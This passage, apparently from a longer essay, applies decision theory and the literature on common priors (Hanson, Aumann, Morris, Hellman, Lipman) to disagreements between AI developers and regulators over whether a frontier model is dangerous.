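*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2006), formalizes a similar idea. Every prior has a cause, and some causes discredit the prior. His later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, gives the example of someone who learns that a probe in their brain randomly changed their prior a few minutes ago. They would probably want to change it back.

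The standard model cannot express this reasoning. It treats everyone's prior as fixed and known to all, so it assigns no probability to a party having had a different one. Hanson therefore imagines each party at an earlier stage, before it learns which prior anyone will have. He calls its probabilities at that stage a pre-prior. A pre-prior covers both ordinary facts, such as whether the AI model is dangerous, and the assignment of priors, such as which party turns out to be the optimist. Parties may have different pre-priors.

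Hanson adds one requirement, the pre-rationality condition. When a party updates its pre-prior on the news of who got which prior, the result must be the prior it actually has. For every event E and every possible assignment of priors,

pre-prior probability of E, given the assignment = probability of E under the party's assigned prior

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's prior that a new model is dangerous is 5% and a regulator's is 20%. Suppose also that different histories could have given the developer the 20% prior and the regulator the 5% prior. The condition then determines the probability of danger that each side's pre-prior must assign in each case.

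| Who got which prior | Probability of danger in the developer's pre-prior | Probability of danger in the regulator's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 5%, regulator 20% (actual) | 5% | 20% |
| Developer 20%, regulator 5% (swapped) | 20% | 5% |

The developer has to believe that the model would be more likely to be dangerous if the priors had been swapped, and the regulator has to believe that it would be less likely. If both think that the swap was as likely as not, then by Bayes' rule the developer must think that it had a 54% chance of ending up as the optimist if the model is safe, but only a 20% chance if the model is dangerous. It must therefore treat its own optimism as a test of the model that gives the right answer more often than not. The regulator must think that the same assignment of priors had a 46% chance if the model is safe and an 80% chance if it is dangerous.

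The two sides therefore disagree about where their priors came from as well as about the model. If they agreed that a swap was equally likely whether or not the model was dangerous, every row of the table would have to show the same probability of danger, but their priors are 5% and 20%. Any two parties who agree about the swap in this way must have the same prior.

Hanson also derives a more general result, that a party who knows its own prior must treat everyone else's as providing no further information about the event. In his example, one of two siblings inherits a gene for optimism. Under Mendel's rules, which sibling gets the gene doesn't depend on whether optimism is justified, so neither can accept those rules and still believe that their own temperament is the accurate one.

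### Where optimism and caution come from

A company or a government department can investigate the origins of its own attitudes more easily than siblings can. At least three causes probably shape those attitudes, and none of them obviously depends on how dangerous a particular model is.

People who think frontier models are too dangerous to sell often avoid working for a company that sells them, although some join because they are worried. People who think governments should leave software alone are unlikely to become regulators. Most of these people chose their employers before the model existed, so their choices can hardly have depended on how dangerous it would turn out to be.

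Commercial pressure gives a developer a reason to hope that an expensive new model is safe, and that reason is just as strong if the model is dangerous. Officials face a different pressure, because the public may blame them for allowing a model that attackers then use, but few people will ever find out that a model they held back was harmless. Some of this pressure may affect an official's decision threshold rather than their belief. Any effect on belief applies to safe and dangerous models alike.

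Each side can reply that it has better reasons for its starting point. The developer's engineers have worked with these models for years, and the regulator may have classified intelligence about attackers. Under Hanson's scheme, both count as information, which the two sides can share or convey through the probabilities they state. Each side would still need to explain why its starting point would be more reliable if both had the same evidence. A long record of accurate forecasts might show this, but nobody has such a record for catastrophes that have never happened.

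This counts equally against both sides, so it gives neither the developer (at 5%) nor the regulator (at 20%) a reason to adopt the other's estimate.

### The debate over pre-rationality

Much of the criticism of Hanson's argument has appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. In *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's "Pre-Rationality"*, Wei Dai (2009) describes an AI whose programmer tosses a coin to decide its prior. Depending on the result, the AI starts out giving a second, unrelated coin either a 60% or a 40% chance of heads. Pre-rationality requires the two tosses to be correlated, but the AI knows that they are not, so it cannot be pre-rational even though it has broken no law of probability.

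Hanson suggested in the comments that the AI should change its prior to whatever the condition requires. Dai answered that an AI with the 60% prior would get 60% again, because the mismatch is in the case where the programmer's coin landed the other way. In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Dai proposed that the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the AI could both settle on 50%, since their situations are symmetrical. A developer at 5% and a regulator at 20% have no such obvious compromise. Averaging their probabilities gives 12.5%, but averaging their log odds gives 10.3%.

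A commenter raised a harder case, in which a sensible woman called Riana wins an AI construction kit in a lottery and builds an AI that gives any lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If the superstitious Sally had won the kit, her AI would have given Sally's next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. It seems absurd that Riana's AI should take this into account. Hanson agreed that Riana's AI is not pre-rational as he had defined the term. He said his main aim was to show that people who are not crazy, and who all believe this of one another, do not agree to disagree.

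This is a large concession, but it leaves little room for reasonable disagreement. A regulator can keep its own prior if it believes that commercial pressure has ruined the developer's judgement. But it is then accusing the developer of faulty reasoning, so it can't also say that the two are reasonable parties with different priors.

Abram Demski (2018), in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, questions whether a condition on pre-priors can constrain anyone, since no real agent has a pre-prior and a standard Bayesian agent is already certain which prior it has. Demski nevertheless shares Hanson's intuition that a robot should repair its beliefs if it learns that a cosmic ray altered them. It also seems reasonable to Demski for two people to do something like averaging their beliefs when they discover that they differ only through genetic chance. But Demski could not find a rule for making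 the correction. Hanson replied that he was adding one constraint on rationality and that a complete method for becoming rational was too much to ask for all at once.

Demski's doubt has less force for institutions. A company can use its records of whom it hired and what it paid them to achieve, rather than an imaginary earlier self, to ask how it came to be optimistic and whether it would have been just as optimistic about a dangerous model. The missing rule is a bigger problem, because a company that learns its prior has a bad origin still doesn't know how far to revise it. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) note in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* that the economist Faruk Gul and others have gone further and doubted whether a common prior means anything if the parties never held it at an earlier stage.

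Dai also asked whether the same reasoning might require everyone to have the same values, since values also come from genes and upbringing. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, so they should not change when only the believer changes, while values are about the person who has them. If he is right, a developer and a regulator with the same evidence should give the same probability of danger, but they can still weigh the harm and the lost revenue differently.

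### Cowen and Hanson on self-favouring beliefs

If different priors are so hard to justify, it is puzzling that intelligent people disagree so much. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, doubt that people disagree because they don't know the theory, since scholars who know Aumann's theorem still disagree, including with one another. They also doubt that people are born with different opinions on each topic, because people can disagree about far more topics than their DNA could encode.

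However, if people are born believing that they reason better than others, that belief alone is enough for any accident to produce a lasting disagreement. For example, two people may form different first impressions of a topic because of their mood or how it was framed, and each then trusts their own impression more. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

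In Cowen and Hanson's example, John believes he reasons better than Mary, but also believes that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary reasoned better than John. They object that John's reasoning may depend on his education or intelligence, but cannot depend on which of the two he happens to be.

They call typical disagreements "dishonest", meaning that people break a standard they apply to others, not that people lie. Nearly everyone objects when a judge hears a case they have an interest in, or when a school administrator favours his own son for a prize. But people rarely notice when they favour their own judgement in the same way, because they can usually point to some evidence of their ability.

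Large institutions could in principle avoid this problem. Cowen and Hanson imagine a company whose employees are irrational but whose chief executive is a truth-seeking Bayesian. The chief executive treats the employees' opinions as data, corrects for their biases and issues rational official statements. Two such companies would not agree to disagree. In an AI dispute, this would require whoever signs the company's safety statement to discount its engineers' enthusiasm, and whoever signs the government's letter to discount its officials' fear of blame.

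The evidence for this diagnosis mostly concerns how individuals judge their own abilities, and Cowen and Hanson present their conclusion as tentative. Although the evidence does not show that self-favouring beliefs caused any particular dispute over an AI model, it is a reason for suspicion when either side attributes the disagreement to the other's poor judgement, as an official did in calling Anthropic "overly confident" during the Fable 5 dispute.

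### What this view predicts about disputes over test results

If a developer and a regulator have a common prior and reason well, sharing all their evidence and opinions should end their disagreement. They may still disagree after sharing everything if their priors differ. Suppose the developer starts at 5% and the regulator at 20%, and both see the same flag and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 8. The developer moves to 30% and the regulator to 67%, although they have no more information to share.

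Sharing evidence is a better test than exchanging probabilities. Lederman shows that people with a common prior can openly stand by different probabilities if the prior they share is not common knowledge. A regulator that wrongly suspects the developer of having a more optimistic prior will discount the developer's probability, and the disagreement can last. If both sides have exactly the same evidence, the regulator no longer needs to interpret the developer's probability. Each side can calculate its own posterior, and these must match if the two sides share a prior and update correctly.

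This view also implies that, with a common prior, a party that has just announced a figure should expect the other's next figure to match it on average, as in the earlier worked example. Hanson says that people often "foresee to disagree" instead, in laboratory experiments and in ordinary life.

A developer and a regulator could test whether their own disagreements are predictable. After the two shared their evidence on a new model, the developer would announce its probability that the model was dangerous and predict whether the regulator's next figure would be higher or lower. If, over many models, the developer kept correctly predicting a higher figure, the two sides could not both be candid Bayesians with a common prior. Nobody could run this test on the Fable 5 dispute, because neither side published a probability.

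A failed check would not show whether the cause was different priors or faulty reasoning. Adam Brandenburger, Eddie Dekel and Geanakoplos proved that, in games, letting players process information wrongly is equivalent to letting them have different priors. A typical error is to take information at face value. For example, a developer might be reassured because nobody has reported a serious jailbreak, and not ask whether anyone who found one would have reported it.

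The two explanations predict different reactions to criticism. A developer that has made this mistake should revise its estimate when someone points it out, while a developer with a different prior has no mistake to correct. Job changes can also help distinguish the explanations. If a tester leaves a government institute for an AI company and soon gives lower probabilities of danger on the same evidence, the new job has probably affected the tester's judgement, since a prior should not change with a person's employer.

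## The view that rational parties may start from different priors

The laws of probability govern how a party revises its prior when evidence arrives, but they constrain the prior itself only by requiring that its probabilities be consistent with one another. A developer and a regulator could therefore start from different priors without either making a mistake.

### Personal probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea its standard form in 1954. He inferred a person's probabilities from their choices. If an official would rather bet on a model being dangerous than on a die showing six, for the same prize, the official's probability of danger is above one in six. Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they had one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities, which measure how much they value each outcome. None of the conditions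 links one person's choices to another's.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let utilities differ between people but not priors, since Savage's theory makes probabilities just as personal as utilities. Aumann defended this difference by appealing to the habit of consulting experts, but the habit supports it less than it seems to. Someone with an unusual prior has as much reason as anyone else to consult a person who has seen more evidence. In the hard case, where two experts have seen the same evidence and disagree, the habit does not settle whom to believe.

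In *Trade and Information*, Morris (2009) describes the common prior as a meaningful assumption that does not follow from what economists have traditionally meant by rationality. He adds that people trade more in financial markets than anyone can explain without differences in belief, and concludes that models of those markets need to relax the assumption.

### Starting points for a technology without a record

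Priors matter most where data are scarce. Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, imagines traders pricing a new asset that either pays a dividend in each period or does not. Nobody knows the chance of a dividend and there is no history to consult. One trader treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Another has read the statistician Harold Jeffreys and uses his prior, which puts more weight on chances near the two extremes. After s dividends in t periods, their probabilities of a dividend in the next period are

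(s + 1)/(t + 2) for the first trader and (s + ½)/(t + 1) for the second.

Morris thought both were perfectly reasonable. He noted that, despite many attempts, nobody had found a generally accepted way to choose a prior in a state of ignorance.

The same formulas apply if the periods are releases of frontier models and the dividends are catastrophes. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, the first formula gives a 4.5% chance that the next release causes one, and the second gives 2.4%. After 100 such releases, the chances are 0.98% and 0.50%. Both fall towards zero, but as long as no catastrophe occurs, the first remains about twice the second. For a catastrophe of a given size, the expected harm from the next release is therefore also about twice as large under the first formula.

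Real developers and regulators have even more room to differ. The formulas assume that every release carries the same unknown risk, but a model that can break into hardened networks may be riskier than all its predecessors. If few past models resemble it, the record hardly constrains anyone's estimate of its risk. Each side then has to reason by analogy, perhaps with ordinary software or with weapons, and there is little evidence yet about which analogy is better.

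This is a strong argument that rational parties can hold different priors about frontier AI, but it does less to explain why companies and governments hold the priors they do. If ignorance were the only cause of the difference, optimism would be about as common in governments as in companies, and Hanson's question about where each side's prior came from would still need an answer.

### One body of evidence, several rational opinions

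Philosophers debate the same issue without game theory. Levinstein (2015), in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, defines uniqueness as the thesis that, for any claim and any total body of evidence, there is exactly one maximally rational probability. Permissivism is the thesis that there is sometimes more than one. Levinstein finds uniqueness implausible at first glance because the best-informed economists and physicists would still disagree after pooling everything they knew.

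A permissivist can reject some priors that obey the laws of probability. On Levinstein's version, a rational person with ordinary evidence must give more than a 10% chance to rain falling somewhere on Earth in the next decade. A permissivist of this kind could accept priors of 2% and 20% that a model is dangerous and still reject a developer's prior of one in a trillion.

Many philosophers think that if permissivism is true, two rational people who discover that they disagree may both keep their views. Levinstein argues that they should at least move towards each other. Suppose Alice plans to ignore whatever probability Bob announces, although she considers him fully rational and knows that he will have the same evidence. Her plan makes sense only if Bob's probability adds no information about the truth to her own, which is a strong assumption. A poll of 500 voters is less accurate than a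 poll of 5,000, but it still adds information. To ignore him, Alice has to treat Bob as a noisy copy of herself, while admitting that she has no objective reason to prefer her way of reasoning to his.

How far this applies to a developer depends on how well it can predict the regulator's posterior. If the developer knows the regulator's prior, and both have seen the same flag and interpreted it the same way, it can calculate that posterior and learns nothing from hearing it. If the regulator's figure surprises the developer, the regulator may have noticed something in the logs, and the developer should revise its own estimate. In the disputes of 2026 neither side had published a prior, so each had some reason to treat the other's alarm or calm as new information.

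Levinstein also presents an argument that would refute permissivism. If people should defer to any set of probabilities they know to be rational, two people who learn that they are both rational must agree completely. He suggests the reply that a person may sometimes treat their own attraction to one rational prior as evidence that it is accurate, though he concedes that this may seem desperate. A developer who made this reply would still have to answer Hanson's objection about where its optimism came from.

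### Whether a shared starting point means anything

Economists usually assume that everyone once had the same information and the same prior, and then learned different things. Gul (1998) objected to this account in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. On one reading of the theory, the players really did hold priors at an earlier stage. On the other, there was no earlier stage, and a player's "type" only records what the player believes now, what it believes about the others' beliefs, and so on. According to the paper's abstract, the first reading is "distinctively non-Bayesian", and the second makes the prior stage meaningless, so assumptions about it can't be interpreted.

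There is a stage before any particular test, but by then a developer and a regulator have been learning different things for years. Hellman (2007) objects in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* that people receive different sensory data from birth, so there was never a moment when everyone had the same information.

This creates a difficulty for both views. If 2% and 20% are just the two sides' estimates before the latest test, the difference might come from older private information, and Aumann's supporters could then explain it. The claim that the parties have no common prior is stronger. It means that no single prior, whether held at some earlier time or only imagined, could have produced all their current beliefs.

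The game theorist Dov Samet found a way to check whether people have a common prior from their current beliefs alone. Hellman explains it with two economists, Adam and Eve. Someone asks Eve what return she expects on a share, then asks Adam what he expects Eve's answer was, then asks Eve what she expects Adam's answer to that was, and so on without end. A second series starts with Adam. The two have a common prior exactly when both series settle on the same number, whatever quantity the questions are about.

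In the earlier example, the developer and the regulator shared a prior of 10%, but the developer privately saw a flag and the regulator a clean result. The series that starts with the developer runs 47.1%, 7.6%, 13.6%, 9.8%, and the one that starts with the regulator runs 2.4%, 21.6%, 9.3%, 11.1%. Both are approaching 10%. If the developer instead starts at 2% and the regulator at 20%, and both know this and have no private evidence, each knows the other's answer. The series that starts with the developer then stays at 2%, and the one that starts with the regulator stays at 20%.

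A common prior can therefore be meaningful without an earlier stage, and Bonanno and Nehring reached the same conclusion by another route in their reply to Gul and others. Yossi Feinberg proved that people have a common prior if and only if it cannot be common knowledge that they disagree about something. But Morris points out that, without an earlier stage, assuming a common prior then amounts to assuming that people never openly agree to disagree, so the assumption can't also explain why they don't.

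The common prior assumption is also restrictive. Suppose each side privately sees either a flag or a clean result. Each side then has one probability that the other saw a flag if its own result was a flag, and another if its own result was clean, which makes four probabilities in total. A common prior over the four possible pairs of results has only three free numbers, because its probabilities must add up to 100%, so any three of the beliefs determine the fourth. In the earlier example, both sides hold beliefs of 43% after a flag and 12% after a clean result. If the regulator's 12% were 15% and the other three beliefs stayed the same, no common prior would fit.

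Hellman and Samet proved a general version of this in *How common are common priors?* (2012). In games of the kind Harsanyi described, only a vanishingly small part of all possible beliefs fits a common prior. Real parties may still have one, since nobody draws beliefs at random, and two sides might share a prior because they reason from the same facts. But the result does mean that the common prior needs an argument in its favour and is a poor neutral default.

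### The formal definition

A game without a common prior has six parts:

1. Players, numbered i = 1 to n. Here they are the developer and the regulator.
2. A set of states Ω. Each state ω specifies whether the model is dangerous and what the tests showed.
3. A set of types Tᵢ for each player. A player's type tᵢ is everything it has learned.
4. A set of actions Aᵢ for each player, such as releasing a model or holding it back.
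5. A payoff uᵢ(a, ω) for each player, which depends on everyone's actions a and on the state.
6. A prior pᵢ for each player, which assigns a probability to every combination of a state and the players' types.

The whole list is common knowledge, including every player's prior. Only the types are private.

Each player applies Bayes' rule to its own prior. After learning its type tᵢ, it gives probability pᵢ(ω, t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) to the state being ω and the other players' types being t₋ᵢ. A strategy sᵢ chooses an action for each type the player might be. The strategies form an equilibrium, known as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, if every type of every player chooses the action that maximises

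Σ pᵢ(ω, t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), ω),

where the sum runs over all states and all types of the other players. Each player works out its expected payoff with its own probabilities, even though it knows that the others would calculate it differently.

Harsanyi's standard game is the special case in which all the priors are the same. A game with different priors can still be equivalent to this case, because a player acts only after learning its type, so the probability it previously gave to being that type has no effect. As Morris states the condition, a game has a common prior if and only if some single prior p* would give every player the beliefs it has after learning its type.

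### The same test with priors of 2% and 20%

Suppose the developer's prior that a new model is dangerous is 2% and the regulator's is 20%. They run the test from the earlier examples and both see the result. They agree that the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a flag multiplies anyone's odds by 8 and a clean result multiplies them by 2/9.

| Evidence both have seen | Developer's probability of danger | Regulator's probability of danger | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
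|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 20.0% | 18 | 2.51 |
| One clean result | 0.45% | 5.3% | 5 | 2.51 |
| One flag | 14.0% | 66.7% | 53 | 2.51 |
| Two independent flags | 56.6% | 94.1% | 37 | 2.51 |
| Three independent flags | 91.3% | 99.2% | 8 | 2.51 |

The last column never changes. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

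Both sides multiply their odds by the same factor after each test result, so the ratio between their odds doesn't change. The regulator starts with odds of 1 to 4 and the developer with odds of 1 to 49, so the regulator's odds remain 12.25 times the developer's after every test.

The gap in percentage points, which is the one people notice, follows a different pattern. A single flag widens it from 18 points to 53. Both sides respond to that flag in exactly the same way, but an onlooker might conclude that it had divided them or that one side had refused to accept it. Two more flags nearly close the gap. The difference in priors is equivalent to about 1.2 flags, so the regulator starts slightly beyond the point the developer reaches after seeing one.

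The two sides also expect different test results. The developer puts the chance of a flag at 11.4%, and the regulator puts it at 24%. A party's predictions about future tests are therefore evidence about its prior, and a company or an institute could easily write them down.

The example is mild because both sides read the test the same way. Morris calls such priors concordant. Suppose instead that the developer thinks the test also flags 40% of safe models. A flag then only doubles the developer's odds. After three flags the developer is at 14.0% and the regulator at 99.2%. Each new flag widens the gap in log-odds, so shared evidence need not bring them closer together.

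The Fable 5 dispute, which concerned what a narrow jailbreak showed about the safeguards, looks more like this second case. If different priors explain it, the parties probably differed mostly in their beliefs about how jailbreaks relate to danger, rather than in how optimistic or alarmed they were in general.

### Whether different priors could explain anything at all

Aumann complained that different priors can account for any behaviour, and others have continued to make this complaint since the debate of the 1990s. In *Learning under Diverse World Views*, Mailath and Samuelson (2019) write that models with different priors "impose virtually no discipline" on how one agent's beliefs relate to another's. They prefer a theory in which agents use different models of the world but anchor their beliefs to data about the events they consider relevant.

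Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, replies that even without a common prior there is a limit to how far two parties can openly disagree. For each party he collects all the priors that could have produced its current beliefs. He then finds the pair, one from each collection, that are closest together. To measure how far apart two priors are, he adds up the differences between the probabilities they give to each state, ignoring signs, and halves the total. The result for the closest pair is the prior distance ε, which lies between 0 and 1. If it is common knowledge that one party gives an event probability η₁ and the other gives it η₂, then

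|η₁ − η₂| ≤ ε.

When ε is zero, the parties have a common prior, and the inequality becomes Aumann's theorem. When ε is small, they can openly disagree only a little.

Before the test in the example, the prior distance is 0.18, and the parties disagree by 18 points, the most that distance allows. If each then ran its own private test, the limit could not rise above 18 points, because each side's original prior would still be one of those that could have produced its beliefs. A public flag can raise the limit, because Hellman's limit applies given what is already common knowledge, which would then include the flag. Only the states with a flag remain, the prior distance among them is 0.526, and the parties can openly disagree by 53 points.

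The limit is therefore least useful for rare disasters. Suppose the developer's prior is 0.1% and the regulator's is 1%. These priors are less than one percentage point apart, so they are nearly common by Hellman's measure. After three public flags, the developer's probability rises to 33.9% and the regulator's to 83.8%, a gap of 50 points.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, were early to apply these ideas to people who oversee AI. They proposed research on a service that would help members of an oversight committee, or rival development teams, resolve disagreements about facts. They cited Aumann's theorem, Aaronson's result on the length of conversations and Hellman's limit, and suggested that researchers might derive an efficiently computable version of the limit. They also warned that a service that pushed too hard for agreement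 could lead a committee into groupthink. Such a service would have to recalculate the limit after every public test result, because a committee relying on the limit calculated at its first meeting would badly underestimate how much its members could come to disagree.

Hellman thus answers the literal charge that anything can happen, but he doesn't say how far apart the priors of a real developer and regulator are. The 2% and 20% example suggests a better constraint, which is to keep the priors fixed from one test to the next. If the two sides interpret tests in the same way, the regulator's odds should stay about 12 times the developer's, whatever the results. An analyst could estimate the ratio from one evaluation and check it on the next. If the ratio jumped whenever a result threatened a product already on sale, that would be evidence against different priors as the explanation and in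 favour of different stakes or strategic talk.

### What the parties' beliefs about each other could reveal

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows that finitely many rounds of questions about beliefs cannot establish that two sides lack a common prior, provided neither side rules out anything the other considers possible. Suppose an investigator asks both sides for their probabilities, then what each thinks the other's probability is, then what each thinks the other thinks about that, and so on. For any finite number of rounds, Lipman constructs a model with a common prior that would produce the same answers.

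In his example, one player gives a proposition a probability of 2/3 and another gives it 1/3, and neither has private information. His simplest construction imitates this with four equally likely states. In AI terms, the model is dangerous in states D1 and D2 and safe in S1 and S2. The regulator can tell only whether the state is S2, and the developer can tell only whether it is D2. If the true state is D1, the regulator considers D1, D2 and S1 possible and gives danger a probability of 2/3. The developer considers D1, S1 and S2 possible and gives it 1/3, so their probabilities match those in his example even though they share a prior.

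One more question would reveal a difference between this model and the original example. In the original, each player knows the other's probability, but here the regulator gives a 1/3 chance to state D2, in which the developer would be certain of the danger. Lipman shows that adding more copies of each state can hide the difference for any finite number of rounds of questions. Matching ten rounds takes 2,048 states. Only the infinite series of beliefs can show whether the players share a prior, which is why Samet's test needs infinite series.

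Lipman's result implies that no finite interview could establish whether a developer and a regulator share a prior. If this makes the claim that their priors differ seem empty, the same objection applies to the claim that they share one. Lipman also warns that players may behave very differently in two games even when their beliefs match to a high order. The two explanations may therefore still lead to different predictions about what a company or a government will do.

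The problem also has a practical workaround. Lipman's imitations replace a difference in priors with a difference in information. In the four-state model, the regulator would have noticed something about the AI model in one state, and the developer would have noticed something in another. An investigator with access to the test logs can look for both. If the two sides have the same evidence, the advocate of a common prior has to locate the missing information somewhere less accessible, such as the parties' upbringing, and this explanation begins to look as flexible as the appeal to different priors it was meant to replace.

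### How the players would learn each other's strategies

Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, conclude that only quite restrictive assumptions would justify using Nash equilibrium without a common prior as the end point of learning. In an equilibrium each player responds correctly to the others' strategies, which players could learn by meeting many times. But players with enough experience to predict one another should also have seen how often each state occurs, and by then their priors about it should no longer differ.

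The objection is strong in the 2% and 20% example. Suppose the developer and the regulator test a long series of similar models and 17% of them are flagged. If both accept the test's error rates, they can work out that about 10% of the models are dangerous, because a mix of 10% dangerous and 90% safe models would produce flags at that rate. The developer expected 11.4% of the models to be flagged and the regulator expected 24%, so both should revise their views of the next model.

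But the calculation depends on the test's error rates, which are hard to learn. To measure how often the test flags safe models, someone has to know which flagged models were safe, and if a company holds a model back, no one sees what it would have done. A developer could learn to predict a regulator's reaction to flags perfectly without learning how often the reaction was justified. Frontier models also change too fast for anyone to learn much about this year's models from last year's.

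In June 2026 neither side had much relevant experience. Mayer Brown called the Commerce Department's directive unprecedented, and Anthropic could hardly have learned from past cases how officials would respond to a report like Amazon's. This inexperience makes it more plausible that the two sides started from different priors, and less plausible that they were in equilibrium.

Rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce each developed in 1984, requires less of the players. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do that gives weight only to rationalizable actions. To find these actions, one deletes every action that no belief could justify, then every action that could be justified only if another player might choose a deleted one, and repeats this until no more can be deleted. The players need to know each other's priors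 and payoffs, but they need no history.

For example, suppose both sides have a decision threshold of 30% and have just seen one flag. The regulator puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 66.7%, so it will restrict the model if the developer releases it, whatever else it believes about the developer. This eliminates "permit" as an option. The developer puts the probability at 14.0% and would like to release, but releasing made sense only if the regulator might permit it. If a forced withdrawal is worse for the developer than a voluntary delay, "release" is eliminated too. The developer holds back a model that it considers 86% likely to be safe, even though it has never dealt with this regulator.

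In many games the procedure deletes little, so several outcomes remain possible. Giving up equilibrium to answer Dekel and colleagues therefore makes it harder to answer Aumann's complaint that the theory predicts too little.

### The dispute over models of war

Political scientists had a similar argument about war. In 2004 Alastair Smith and Allan Stam published a model in which two nations bargain while holding different priors about which of them would win a war fought to the finish. Both nations learn the same information from each battle. In the model, this difference in priors is one of the basic causes of war.

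Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that Smith and Stam had no good reason to give up the common prior. Smith and Stam had argued that nations with a common prior would have to draw the same conclusion from the same event, and that real nations often don't. Fey and Ramsay used small examples to show that nations with a common prior can draw different conclusions from the same event. In one example there are six equally likely states, and country A would win a war in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. Country A knows that the state is 2, 5 or 6, and country B knows that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both give A a 1/3 chance of winning. Then both learn that the state is not 3. Country A's estimate stays at 1/3 because it had already ruled out state 3, while country B's rises to 1/2.

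Two countries that had agreed came to disagree after hearing the same news, because one of them already knew it. Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 may have worked the same way. So when a developer and a regulator diverge after a shared event, the divergence alone is not evidence that they have different priors.

Fey and Ramsay also thought the explanation was close to empty. In their view, saying that nations fight because their priors differ was the informational counterpart of saying that "nations fight wars because they like to". A theorist who keeps the common prior has to explain how beliefs came to differ and why they later converged. Smith and Stam (2006) replied in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that their approach was useful for their original question of how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their disagreements during a war.

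Each pair was partly right. Private information can explain more than Smith and Stam allowed, but Fey and Ramsay's examples work only while each country knows something the other does not. They concede that rational countries with a common prior will not fight an inefficient war when it is common knowledge that one of them will lose and that both have a better alternative. The corresponding dispute over an AI model is one in which both sides have shared their logs and explained their reasoning but still openly hold different probabilities, and Fey and Ramsay's examples do not cover it.

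They end by asking what different priors could represent, if not differences in education, culture or experience, all of which they count as information. Morris's traders illustrate one answer. The second trader uses Jeffreys's prior because she has read Jeffreys. Her reading is part of her education, but it isn't evidence about the asset, just as an engineer's cheerfulness isn't evidence about an AI model.

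## The view that the two sides have different stakes, not different beliefs

A developer and a regulator can give the same probability that a model is dangerous and still disagree about releasing it, because they stand to gain and lose different things. If that happened in 2026, different priors do not explain their dispute. Their stakes may also have led them to state beliefs they did not hold.

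### The decision threshold

Suppose a party gains b by releasing a model that proves safe and loses l by releasing one that proves dangerous, while holding the model back brings it neither. If its probability of danger is p, its expected gain from a release is

(1 − p) × b − p × l,

which is above zero whenever

p < b/(b + l).

The right-hand side is the party's decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of l to b, so it stays the same if both stakes double.

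A developer with b = 1 and l = 4 has a threshold of 20%, and a regulator with b = 1 and l = 19 has a threshold of 5%. Suppose both start with a 2% prior and see one flag from the test in the earlier examples, which raises their probability to 14.0%. The developer expects a gain of 0.30 from a release, while the regulator expects a loss of 1.81. The developer releases the model and the regulator blocks it, although they agree about everything the test was meant to measure. They would disagree in the same way about any model for which they both hold a probability between 5% and 20%.

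### Why actions do not reveal beliefs

In terms of odds, a party releases the model when

odds of danger × l/b < 1.

The choice depends only on this product, so an observer cannot tell from the parties' actions alone whether they differ in their odds or their stakes. The table compares three cases after a single flag.

| Case | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Both believe 14.0%, thresholds of 20% and 5% | 0.163 × 4 = 0.65, releases | 0.163 × 19 = 3.1, blocks |
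| Beliefs of 14.0% and 66.7%, both with a threshold of 20% | 0.163 × 4 = 0.65, releases | 2 × 4 = 8, blocks |
| Both believe 14.0%, thresholds of 20% and 2% | 0.163 × 4 = 0.65, releases | 0.163 × 49 = 8, blocks |

A regulator with a 20% prior and a 20% threshold for acting behaves exactly like one with a 2% prior and a 2% threshold. More tests would not make them behave differently, because each result multiplies both regulators' odds by the same likelihood ratio.

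This is a case of what decision theorists call the identification problem. Savage's method of inferring an official's probabilities from bets assumes that the prize is worth the same to the official whether or not the model is dangerous. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, shows how the method fails without this assumption, using the example of a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. If a dollar were then worth twice as much to her, she would bet as though his chance were 18%.

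An earlier version of the paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), gives the general result that choices fit any belief if one rescales the value of the outcomes to match. Aumann and Savage discussed the problem in their letters, and Savage wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Tsakas proposes asking the official about the reliability of a report, so that the official is in effect betting on the report and not on the danger. Suppose an analyst shows an official a report that flags the model, and says there is a 50% chance that the report is pure noise. The official then estimates how likely the report is to be noise if the model turns out to be dangerous, and how likely if it turns out to be safe. An official who puts the chance of danger at 14.0%, and who would raise it to 56.6% after a genuine flag, should answer about 20% and 66%.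 The analyst can work backwards from those two answers to a belief of about 14%.

The method works only if, once it is clear whether the model was dangerous, the official has no stake in whether the report was noise. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would not have met this condition, because after an attack, officials would be in more trouble for having ignored a genuine warning than a worthless one.

### What developers and officials stand to gain and lose

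Revenue is the obvious part of a developer's b. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A coming share sale can push the threshold in either direction, since a disaster just before it would be unusually expensive.

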